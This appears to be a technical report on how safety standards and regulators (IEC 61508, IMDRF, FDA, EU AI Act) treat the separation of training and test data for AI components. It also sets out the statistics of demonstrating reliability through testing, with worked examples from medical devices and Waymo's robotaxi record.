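IEC 61508 is the basic standard for industrial safety functions, such as using a camera and a neural network to stop a robot arm when a person comes near. Its 2010 edition long predates the widespread use of neural networks in industry. Like ISO 26262, it grades the independence of assessors. A separate person may be enough for the least critical functions, while the most critical ones need a separate organisation. The standard has no comparable scale for training and test data.

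ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) was written to connect this older approach with AI. It classifies applications by how the system uses AI and by how well existing safety methods fit the technology. The first criterion separates models that make decisions in a safety function, as with the robot, from models that only help engineers during development. The second has three classes. In class I, engineers can apply existing standards in full. In class II, they can't, but other methods can establish the required safety properties. In class III, no known set of methods is sufficient. A neural network that stops a robot might fall into class II, and its developer would need additional evidence, such as a test on well-separated data.

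TR 5469 is a technical report, which provides information and contains no requirements. A developer therefore cannot "comply" with it in the usual sense, and an assessor cannot fail a product for departing from it. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification, which may contain requirements. Buyers of industrial equipment could write any such requirements into their contracts, though the specification would still not be law.

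ECSS (2024), the European space standards body, has a handbook on machine learning for spacecraft, which gives advice rather than requirements. The handbook covers the data process, robustness to changes in the input, and tests after engineers have optimised a trained model. Space projects have particular difficulty with independent data, because a team may have no images from the place its spacecraft will visit and so have to test on simulated ones.

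### Four kinds of separation compared

In the table, "argue" means that the manufacturer has to justify its own choice, and "grade" means that the demand rises with criticality.

| Text | Separate records | Separate groups, such as drives or runways | Separate source | Separate team | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Require, but may relax at low criticality | Argue: the applicant sets the level | No general demand, but new data for a changed domain | Grade, for checking the work | Guidance, which EASA can apply to a project |
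| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft | Draft | Draft | Draft | None yet |
| ISO/PAS 8800 with ISO 26262 | Argue | Argue | Argue | Grade, for assessors | Voluntary |
| UL 4600 | Argue | Argue | Argue | Require, for assessment | Voluntary |
| UN regulation on automated driving | Argue | Argue | Argue | Require, through the authorities | Binding where countries apply it |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | No requirements | No requirements | No requirements | No requirements | Information only |
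| ECSS handbook | No requirements | No requirements | No requirements | No requirements | Advice only |

The requirements for a separate team mostly concern the people who check the work. Even an entirely independent assessor from another organisation may receive only test footage that the developers filmed on roads they chose, with labels from their usual contractor. To make the test data more independent too, the manufacturer could let the assessor pick some of the test roads and keep that footage from the developers until the model is final.

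## What do medical regulators and the EU AI Act require?

Medical regulators are more specific than EASA about what can link training data to test data. In October 2021 the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published ten principles in *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development*. Under the fourth principle, training and test data should be "appropriately independent of one another", and developers should address every potential source of dependence, including patients, data acquisition and sites.

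The word "appropriately" leaves the degree of separation to the manufacturer, which has to match it to the places where it will sell the device.

### From three regulators to an international text

IMDRF then adopted the principles. Its 2024 consultation draft was identical to the 2021 text, according to *IMDRF publishes AI/ML guiding principles echoing US, UK, Canadian regulators* (Al-Faruque, 2024). *IMDRF finalizes good machine learning practice, software risk documents* (Al-Faruque and Mezher, 2025) described the final January 2025 version as "practically identical" too. But the fourth principle in IMDRF's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025) has a new sentence: "The extent of external validation is proportionate to risk." The 2021 principles did not mention external validation.

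IMDRF does not define external validation there or say how much of it a given level of risk requires. It makes sense to use more outside hospitals to test software that clears scans without a doctor than to test software that only reorders a radiologist's worklist. Proportionality is a weaker reason to skip outside data altogether, because even one external data set can expose a serious shortcut, as DeGrave and colleagues showed with COVID-19 X-rays.

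The 2021 principle on reference standards called for the best available methods, while the 2025 version calls for a standard that is fit for purpose and a written reason for choosing it. A manufacturer could therefore justify using a panel of radiologists when biopsies cover only some of the patients. IMDRF also added geographical location and medical condition to the patient characteristics that the data should represent.

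Each regulator decides whether to adopt the principles. In a report dated 1 September 2026, nine IMDRF members, including the US, the EU, the UK, China and Japan, say they have fully implemented them (IMDRF, 2026). Australia has done so in part, and Brazil and Russia have not. The regulators rate themselves, and "implemented" means that a regulator follows the principles, not that it has made them law.

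### The draft life-cycle framework

IMDRF's April 2026 draft framework covers a device from planning to withdrawal. It places external validation of the model before clinical evaluation of the whole device. A device can pass external validation and still fail clinical evaluation. For example, a model might find 95% of cancers in scans from outside hospitals but make no difference to patients if its alerts arrive after the radiologist has signed the report.

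IMDRF lists several kinds of study for clinical evaluation, from which manufacturers should choose according to the device's use and risk. They include simulations, studies of existing records, prospective studies, and "silent mode" studies, in which the device runs but clinicians cannot see its output. A silent study can't show how clinicians respond to the device, so a device that advises clinicians also needs a study of people and software working together.

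The draft's example of external validation is only a test on data separate from the training data. Suppose a manufacturer has scans of 5,000 patients from six hospitals, trains its model on 4,000 and tests it on the other 1,000. This test fits the example, but every test scan comes from a hospital that also supplied training data, so the test provides little evidence of how the model performs outside the training environment. IMDRF could fix this by requiring test data from sites that supplied no training data.

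IMDRF also suggests that clinical evidence from one country may sometimes support decisions about another, if patients, diseases and medical practices have similar documented characteristics. For a learned component, the equipment should be similar too. Zech and colleagues' networks could identify the hospital and even the department an X-ray came from, so similar patients don't guarantee similar images. Elsewhere in the draft, IMDRF names scanner models as a cause of differences in performance.

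Two other suggestions for keeping test data usable are that manufacturers track how often they use each data set and retire overused ones early, and that they prevent duplicates when they combine data from several sources. IMDRF suggests checking an authorised device on a hospital's own past records, or releasing it to a few sites before the rest.

IMDRF took comments on the draft framework from 11 April to 11 July 2026 (IMDRF, 2026). In August, the working group's page, *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning-enabled*, still listed the framework as a work item, and IMDRF's September report did not include it among the final documents. Even a final version would not bind manufacturers, because IMDRF describes the framework as neither regulation nor guidance.

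### The FDA's draft guidance

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance, more detailed than the principles, on what manufacturers should submit for AI-enabled device software. Under the draft, manufacturers should explain where each data set came from, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, and what its limitations are. They should describe the controls that keep test data separate from development data, and show that the patients, sites and equipment in the test data represent the intended use. They should also explain how they established the reference standard, including what they did when experts disagreed.

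Provenance information can reveal links between training and test data that no test score would show. A manufacturer might buy training scans from one data company and test scans from another, without knowing that both companies got them from the same hospital. A reviewer who sees only two company names would think the sources were separate.

The FDA also asks for results broken down by relevant subgroups, such as patient age, sex and race, and by site and equipment. Suppose a model finds 92% of cancers across five hospitals with equal numbers of cases. It could be finding 95% at four of them and only 80% at the fifth, perhaps because that hospital has an older scanner. A manufacturer that reported only the average would hide the problem from other hospitals with the same scanner.

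The guidance was still a draft in October 2026. *Device makers wary of FDA guidance for AI-enabled software functions* (McCarty, 2025) reports that two large trade associations argued that the draft partly repeated existing guidance. For fiscal 2026, the FDA put the final version on its B-list of documents to publish if resources permit. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the final version is now a top priority for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027.

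The final version may have a different title. RAPS reports in *FDA to refer to AI as 'super intelligence' going forward* that the FDA has decided to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its policy documents.

### Testing a model that changes

When a manufacturer retrains an authorised model, the old test results no longer apply to the product. A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new submission to the FDA. Under a law passed in 2022, a manufacturer can instead ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and their benefits and risks. Changes that follow the plan do not need a new submission.

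The FDA issued guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024, and National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025) dates the final version to August 2025. The guidance asks manufacturers to describe in advance how they will collect new data, keep test data out of training and tuning, and decide whether an update passes. For software that finds lung nodules, a plan to support a new scanner might have four steps:

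1. Collect scans from the new scanner at several hospitals, and assign each hospital to either training or testing.
2. Retrain the model without giving the developers access to the test scans.
3. Run the current and new versions on the same test scans, from both old and new scanners.
4. Release the new version only if it meets the limits in the plan.

If the plan limits only the drop in performance from one version to the next, small losses can add up. For example, if each version may find up to 1 percentage point fewer nodules than the one before, five updates could lower the model's sensitivity from 94% to 89% even though each update passed. A fixed minimum for every version, such as 93%, would prevent this. Frequent updates also increase the risk of overfitting to a reused test set, so the plan should include the FDA's conditions for reusing test cases.

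New data from hospitals that already use the device bring a risk of incorporation bias, because the software's findings may have influenced the doctors' diagnoses. IMDRF warns of such feedback loops in models that continue to learn after release. The manufacturer should get diagnoses from doctors who have not seen the software's output, at least for the test cases.

IMDRF would also let manufacturers use change control plans to adapt a device to individual hospitals, where regulators allow it. It distinguishes "customization" (choosing from settings the manufacturer has already validated) from "localization" (retraining the model on local data). Both can turn a hospital's records into development data. If a hospital uses its records from January to September to choose an alert threshold, it should test that threshold on different patients, such as those arriving from October to December.

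### How the EU AI Act defines test data

The EU AI Act came into force in August 2024. It classes an AI medical device as high-risk if the device needs assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products before they go on sale. Article 3 defines three types of data.

| Term in the Act | Use of the data | Separation from the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Fitting the system's learnable parameters | |
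| Validation data | Evaluating the trained system and tuning its other settings | None required: the validation set may be part of the training set |
| Testing data | Providing an "independent evaluation" to confirm expected performance before the system goes on sale or into use | Implied, but the Act does not state how much |

Under the Act, developers use validation data for tuning. They can take these data from the training set as a fixed or variable split, and a variable split would cover cross-validation.

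The EU's AI Act uses "validation" for tuning a model, while its Medical Device Regulation uses the word in the medical sense, so one manufacturer's file may contain both meanings. The EU tells IMDRF that it has implemented the forum's 2022 definitions, but those definitions advise against using "validation" for tuning.

In the EU AI Act's definition of testing data, "independent" describes the evaluation, not the data, and the Act does not specify what the evaluation must be independent of. The most natural reading is that test data must be separate from both the training and validation data, because the Act allows only the validation set to overlap with the training data. The Act does not require the test data to come from different patients, hospitals or sources, or the tester to come from outside the company.

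A manufacturer could therefore put one scan of a patient in the training set and another in the test set, and argue that it had complied. A notified body should reject this argument, because a model that recognises patients would score higher than it would on new patients, so the evaluation would not be independent. The Good Machine Learning Practice principles would support that decision, since they list patients as a source of dependence between training and test data.

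### Articles 10 and 15

Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The data must also take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system will be used. The provider, usually the manufacturer, must examine the data for possible biases and gaps, and its data management must cover where the data came from and how staff labelled them.

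The Act allows data sets to meet these quality requirements jointly. If the training set contains many patients over 80 and the test set contains none, the two sets together may represent the intended patients well, but the test does not measure how well the model performs for those over 80. The option is useful when a manufacturer deliberately fills a test set with hard cases, as AMLAS recommends, but it is a poor reason to leave a group of patients out of the test.

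Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their life. In the instructions for use, the provider must state the system's accuracy and how it was measured. The article sets no minimum score and does not require the stated accuracy to come from the testing data, so a provider could mislead buyers by quoting its validation score. For systems that continue to learn in use, Article 15 also requires measures against feedback loops.

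Other parts of the Act strengthen these rules. Article 9 requires the provider to test the system against measures and thresholds set in advance, so the provider cannot choose a pass mark after seeing the result. The provider's technical documentation must describe the main characteristics of the test data and include dated and signed test reports. A notified body can demand full access to the training, validation and testing data where necessary, and must carry out its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory.

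Access to the data may do more to keep test data independent of training data than the definition in Article 3. A notified body that has both the training and test scans can search them for duplicates and shared patients instead of relying on the manufacturer's description. It would still need the manufacturer's data collection records to find subtler links, such as a shared labelling contractor.

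The Act also has an equivalent of the American change control plan. If a system keeps learning after it goes on sale, changes that the provider set out at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications, so they do not require a new assessment.

### Dates and standards

As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these requirements to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Manufacturers should therefore use the dates in the current consolidated text of the Act rather than the 2024 original.

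A second proposal could matter more for medical devices. In December 2025, as part of a revision of the EU's device rules, the Commission proposed that the AI Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to medical devices. The Commission would instead be able to introduce similar requirements later under device law. If the EU adopts this change, those later requirements will determine what device makers have to show about their test data.

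The Commission justified the postponement partly by the lack of harmonised standards, which are European standards that explain how to meet a law in practice. Once the Commission lists one in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a manufacturer that follows it complies with the requirements it covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025, and none of the standards for high-risk systems was ready when the Commission proposed the delay. Their drafts include one on the quality and governance of data sets and another on managing bias.

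The data standard could define "independent evaluation", for instance by requiring that no patient appears in both the training and the test data. IEC's *Artificial intelligence enabled medical devices* (2026) already provides a framework for managing the data used to train, test or validate AI in medical devices. This international specification is voluntary for manufacturers, and following it does not by itself create a presumption of compliance with EU law.

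### Which texts bind?

The AI Act is the only binding law among the texts described here, and its requirements bind only from their dates of application. The EU's Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to provide clinical evidence that a device is safe and performs as intended, but it has no rules on separating training data from test data.

FDA guidance is not binding, even when final. But US law requires manufacturers to support their submissions with adequate evidence, and an FDA reviewer who doubts that the test data are independent can ask for more information or refuse authorisation, so manufacturers have good reason to follow the guidance. A change control plan has more force than guidance once the FDA has authorised it, because a manufacturer whose update departs from the plan may need to make a new submission before releasing it.

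Some American regulations for particular types of device also set binding rules for test data. In 2020 the FDA adopted such a regulation for medical image analysers, which mark suspicious areas on X-rays and similar images. The test data must include enough cases from important groups of patients, and from images acquired in different ways, to estimate performance for each group. The regulation is much more specific about these groups than about independence from the training data.

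The Good Machine Learning Practice principles still have the clearest wording on the independence of training and test data, but they are not legally binding. A manufacturer can address the three sources of dependence they list in the documentation that the AI Act requires. It could state how many patients, scanners and hospitals the training and test data share, and limit its safety claim accordingly.

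## How much test data does a safety claim need?

Under the FDA's rule for medical image analysers, manufacturers need enough test cases to estimate performance in each important group of patients. The number needed depends on the failure rate the manufacturer wants to claim. Fifty-nine cases can support a claim that a model is wrong less than 5% of the time, but supporting a claim of one failure in a billion hours would take hundreds of thousands of years of testing.

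### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The tester finds the value of p for which this chance is only 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this limit is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n trials without failure, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. The 95% describes the test, not the probability that the claim is true. If the true rate were above the limit, n trials without failure would happen less than 5% of the time.

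| Claimed failure rate | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

To pass such a test reliably, a system needs a failure rate much lower than the one claimed. If its true failure rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, it has only a 5% chance of completing 29,956 trials without a failure. If its true rate is ten times lower, it still has about a one in four chance of failing the test.

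The same reasoning applies to operating time. If failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of none in t hours is e^(−λt), and the tester needs about 3/λ hours without failure. Civil aviation commonly requires fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Showing this would take three billion hours, or about 340,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years.

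### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

The aviation requirement is not excessive. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a system barely meeting it has about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered several ways around the problem. Their target was ten times stricter, at one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, a tester running one copy of the system would wait over a million years on average for the first failure, and a tester running 10,000 copies would wait 114 years.

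Engineers can also fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, removing six bugs cut a program's failure rate from 98% to 0.08% of inputs. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and Butler and Finelli estimate that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Progress slows because testing finds the faults that cause frequent failures early, and the faults that remain rarely cause failures. In Littlewood and Strigini's test data from a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failure would rule that out.

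A third idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and put the versions' outputs to a majority vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, the program runs once a second, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about once in 100 million hours. Without independence, this could happen as often as once in 100 hours. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions and a million inputs, in which versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

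Littlewood and Strigini also calculate what a clean test says about the future. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance that a system that has run for t₀ hours without failure will run for another t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore only 50%. The observer can be 95% sure of only the next 53 failure-free hours. To believe after a 1,000-hour test that the system will typically run for a million hours before failing, the observer must practically have believed it before the test.

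According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but notes that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. Many claims about learned components are far more modest. For example, testing can easily check whether a component misses at most 5% of signs, but it may not be able to verify the claim about fatal crashes that this limit is meant to support.

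### Trials that resemble real use

The zero-failure bound applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. For the bound to apply in use, the test cases must follow the same distribution as the system's operational profile, which describes how often the system receives each kind of input.

Suppose the stop-sign detector has no misses in 30,000 independent trials, 5% of which are in fog. The upper bound on its miss rate is 1 in 10,000 for roads with that much fog. But only 1,500 trials were foggy, so the miss rate in fog could be as high as 3/1,500, or 0.2%. In the valley where 40% of frames are foggy, the overall miss rate could then be 0.4 × 0.2% = 0.08%, eight times the original bound.

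The number of scenes in a deliberately hard test set cannot be used in the formula, even if the detector passes them all. A safety case also needs scenes drawn at random from expected use, or a record of each hard scene's conditions so that the results can be reweighted to match expected use.

Counting the right unit matters too. Suppose that once every 5,000 miles, a car meets a school bus that has stopped to let children off. A million miles of testing contains 200 of these encounters. If the car handles them all correctly, the test shows only that it fails in fewer than 1.5% of such encounters.

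### How many trials are 30,000 frames worth?

The other condition is independence, which video frames do not satisfy. If low sun hides a sign in one frame, it probably hides it in the next. Statisticians correct for this by calculating an effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would give the same precision. For n frames in groups of m, with a correlation of ρ between the results of any two frames in a group, it is

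n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

For example, a test set might contain 30,000 frames, 100 from each of 300 drives, with a correlation of 0.1 between frames from the same drive. The divisor is then 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9, so the frames provide about as much evidence as 2,750 independent trials. If the detector makes no mistakes, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 1 in 900, instead of the 1 in 10,000 it would be if all the frames were independent.

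Collecting more frames from the same drives hardly increases the effective sample size. With 1,000 frames per drive, the team would have 300,000 frames but an effective size of only about 2,970, and adding more frames per drive could not raise it above 3,000. Doubling the number of drives would double the effective size.

The correlation is hard to determine because a test without failures provides no information about how failures cluster. The team has to estimate it from earlier versions of the detector or from similar systems. The formula was also made for averages, so applying it to the zero-failure bound is an approximation. A cautious assessor could instead count each drive as one trial, which gives an upper limit of 1% on the probability that a drive contains a failure.

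Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that when tests may be correlated, a record with no failures can sometimes justify less confidence than a record with a few. A likely reason is that a long run without failures could mean either that the system is reliable or that the tests were nearly identical, and scattered failures make the second explanation less plausible.

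### Conservative Bayesian inference

Assessors usually have some opinion of a system before they test it. Bayesian inference expresses that opinion as a probability distribution, called the prior, and combines it with the test results. But after a test with few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the exact shape of the prior, and assessors can seldom justify one shape over another.

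In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a partial belief, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is at most ε", instead of choosing the shape of a full prior distribution. The method then finds, among all the priors that fit this belief, the one that gives the least confidence in the safety claim. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes an early form of the method for a single expert's partial beliefs.

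Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, extended the method to self-driving cars. Let θ be the prior confidence that the rate is at most ε, and p the higher rate that the safety case claims as a limit. In the worst case, the true rate is exactly ε with probability θ, and otherwise just above p. After n miles without failure, the confidence in the claim is then

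θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

They compare the results with a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. Human drivers in the US had 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. The zero-failure bound would require a self-driving car to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver needs only 69 million miles, while one who is 10% confident needs 476 million.

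The saving therefore depends on strong evidence gathered before the road test. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this evidence could come from simulated driving, or from simple safety subsystems that stop the car and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. Assessors could also use the record of similar systems to help set θ, by checking what share of those that passed the same checks later proved sound. For learned driving systems this record is short, so an assessor should be slow to accept 90%.

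The conservative method requires much more driving when deaths occur. To show that a car is 20% safer than human drivers after 43 deaths, it requires 79 billion miles, even with 90% prior confidence, compared with 5 billion in the RAND analysis. No amount of driving can support a claim stricter than ε, because the assessor has expressed no belief about lower rates.

The method can also use evidence from one city to support a claim about another. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles without a death in city A, and its maker wants to make the same claim in city B. If the assessor is certain that B is no more dangerous for the car, no further driving is needed. If the assessor is 99% confident, the car needs another 19 million miles in B. At 80% confidence, it needs 170 million, more than twice as many as in A, because the strong prior belief concerned only A.

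*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies the same idea to a change of season. Evidence from before a change can replace some new testing, but much less than its volume suggests. In the paper's example, 1,000 winter scenarios without failure replace only about 120 summer ones, although the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter.

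### Reliability models for learned classifiers

Some of the prior evidence might come from the learned component itself. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, estimate the probability that a classifier gets its next input wrong:

1. Divide all possible inputs into cells so small that every input in a cell should have the same right answer.
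2. Estimate from data how often inputs in use will fall in each cell.
3. Generate random inputs within each cell and record how often the model is wrong.
4. Multiply each cell's error rate by its frequency and add up the results.

The last step repeats the foggy-valley calculation, using tiny cells instead of weather conditions. The method also tests the model on small variations of the recorded examples, which an ordinary test would not do.

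In the demonstration, the researchers classified points in a square, which they divided into 62,500 cells. A video frame has more than six million numbers, so even splitting each number's range in two would produce more than 2^6,000,000 cells. The researchers acknowledge this problem of scale. They also assume that the data follow the operational profile, although developers often deliberately balance their training data.

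A more worrying problem is that, in cells without data, the method takes the model's most common answer as the correct one. If a detector consistently mistakes snow-covered stop signs for something else, and the data contain no snow, the method will record no errors in those cells. An assessor should therefore ask how much of the expected use falls in cells without data, and treat the model's error rate there as unknown.

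Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) developed the method further in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* and tried it on simulated underwater vehicles and a real ground robot. They also added templates for the safety argument, in which each step of the estimate needs its own justification. They intend the result to supply prior evidence for Bayesian assessments of the whole vehicle, but it can do so only if those justifications hold.

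### Waymo's record

Once a system is in service, its use produces data from situations that nobody had to imagine or stage. The largest public record for a learned driving system comes from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver. It reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths.

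The company's safety data hub gives more detail on the 220.6 million miles to March 2026.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | 94% |

Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. The human figures come from police records and mileage estimates for the same areas, weighted towards the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Waymo also adjusts the human injury rate upwards, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.7 and the reduction about 73%, so the correction accounts for only part of the difference.

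The figure for serious crashes is based on few events. A reduction of 94%, or 47 crashes, implies that Waymo had about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 50. Allowing only for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 83% to 99%.

Waymo has an interest in these results, and its staff developed much of the method, but it publishes the identifiers of the crash reports so that others can repeat the analysis. Insurance claims provide a partial check because they don't depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million miles that found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than among human drivers. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked on the claims research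 with Waymo, so that research is not fully independent either.

Analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Waymo acknowledges other limits. The benchmark doesn't account for the time of day, and the cities have little snow. The benchmark also covers all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, so the comparison supports a claim that the cars improve on current traffic, but not that they match a careful and competent driver. It also leaves out freeways. In November 2026, days after California barred the cars from freeways, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because some had entered closed freeway lanes or failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

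Waymo's 270 million miles cannot be compared directly with Kalra and Paddock's requirement of 275 million, because that requirement is for miles without a death and Waymo's main results combine deaths with serious injuries. The calculation also assumes one unchanging vehicle, but Waymo has changed its software, vehicles and cities. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that tests support a reliability claim only for the software version tested. Waymo's record is strong evidence that its cars have had fewer injury crashes on the streets where they drove, but it does not yet show much about how often the current version will be involved in a death.

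### The school bus recall

A fleet can have a low crash rate and still have a serious fault. In Atlanta and Austin, Waymo's cars drove past school buses that had stopped with red lights flashing and stop arms out. Waymo's pre-deployment checks did not prevent this. The company issued a software recall in December 2025 and said the corrected software had been running on all its cars since 17 November.

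The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that on 6 November 2026 the regulator began examining whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents had occurred after it. More cars and closer attention may explain part of that count, but the fix evidently did not eliminate the fault. As Littlewood and Strigini warn, a repair needs its own evidence, and the miles driven before the repair provide little of it.

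Waymo's recall filing mentioned no collisions, so the fault would not have appeared in any of the crash rates above. To detect it, a monitor has to count encounters with stopped school buses and record what the car did in each.

### Silent trials

A silent trial collects operational data without giving the system control. For example, the stop-sign detector can run in the background while a person drives. The conditions are real, but the system's mistakes cause no harm because nobody acts on its output.

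Silent trials can collect a lot of test data quickly. If 500 drivers each pass ten stop signs a day, the detector has 30,000 encounters in six days. But commuters pass the same signs every day, so those encounters may involve only 5,000 different signs. To test more signs, the team needs more drivers in more places, not a longer trial.

The team also has to establish whether each output was right. For a sign detector, it can compare the outputs with a survey of the signs. For a system that decides when to brake, it needs to know what would have happened without braking. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, point out that a safe outcome after braking does not show that braking was necessary. If no person or system intervened, the recording shows what followed. Otherwise, analysts have to simulate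 what would have happened without the intervention, and the result depends on their model.

In a silent trial, the human driver often intervenes first. Suppose a child steps into the road and the driver brakes before the software would have. The recording cannot show whether the software would have braked in time, or how other road users would have reacted to a car under the software's control. A silent trial is therefore much better evidence about what a system perceives than about how safely it would drive.

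### Monitoring in service

Field monitoring continues after the system takes control. The developer records each decision with the software version, the conditions and enough sensor data for someone to judge the decision later. Monitoring can detect changes that no test before release could have included, such as a new kind of roadworks or an ageing camera.

Test data should record the type of each failure as well as the total number. Salako and Muhammad give an example in which a safety monitor made 50,000 decisions and got four wrong: two needless interventions and two failures to intervene. An assessor who saw only "four failures" in a log could not tell braking for nothing from not braking for a pedestrian. Salako and Muhammad show that even assessors who try to use such coarse data cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

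Some failures do not appear in the system's own log. If the detector misses a stop sign and the car drives through an empty junction without stopping, the log shows an uneventful drive. To find such failures, the developer has to compare the car's behaviour with an independent source, such as a map of surveyed signs, or have people review a random sample of drives in which nothing seemed to go wrong.

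Developers can limit the harm by starting with limited operation. Salako and Muhammad describe a proposal called confidence bootstrapping, in which each period of safe operation justifies a limited further period. Without prior evidence, this would be slow. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a fleet that has driven 19 million miles without a serious failure has a 95% chance of driving one million more without one. If the fleet extended its record by one-nineteenth each time, it would need about 14 steps to double its mileage.

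Staging reduces the number of people exposed to an unproven system, but some are still exposed. If a new car were twice as deadly as the average human driver, about six people would probably die during the 275 million miles of Kalra and Paddock's test. The field data would reveal the problem only through those deaths, so the decision to put the first cars on the road has to rest on other evidence.

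## Does a second kind of evidence raise confidence?

A team that cannot test a system for long enough can add a different kind of evidence, such as a mathematical proof or an expert review. How much this raises confidence depends on whether both kinds of evidence could be wrong for the same reason.

### One pass, two passes

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that a system is safe. A test passes 95% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones. If the system passes, the probability that it is safe becomes

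(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.20) ≈ 83%

Now the system passes a second test with the same pass rates. If the two tests' errors are independent, an unsafe system passes both only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, and the probability that the system is safe rises to 96%. If the second test always gives the same result as the first, it adds no information, and the probability stays at 83%.

Most pairs of tests fall in between. If an unsafe system that has passed the first test has a 60% chance of passing the second, two passes give 88% confidence that the system is safe.

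### Arguments with two legs

Safety engineers call an argument "multi-legged" if separate lines of evidence support the same claim. The safety case for Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, used two legs for the software in the reactor's protection system. One was about the quality of the design process and the other about the finished software.

*On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) analyzes how much a second leg of evidence can add to confidence that a protection system fails on fewer than one in 1,000 demands. The testing leg is a run of 4,603 demands without a failure, which gives 99% confidence in the claim, assuming that the test demands are independent and represent real ones. The proof leg is a mathematical proof that the program matches its formal specification and so contains no faults, assuming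 that the specification captures what the system needs to do.

Let a be the doubt that remains after testing if the testing assumption is true, and p the probability that the assumption is false. In the worst case, the total doubt is

a(1 − p) + p

If a and p are both 1%, the doubt is about 2%. More testing reduces a but not p, so it cannot bring the doubt below p.

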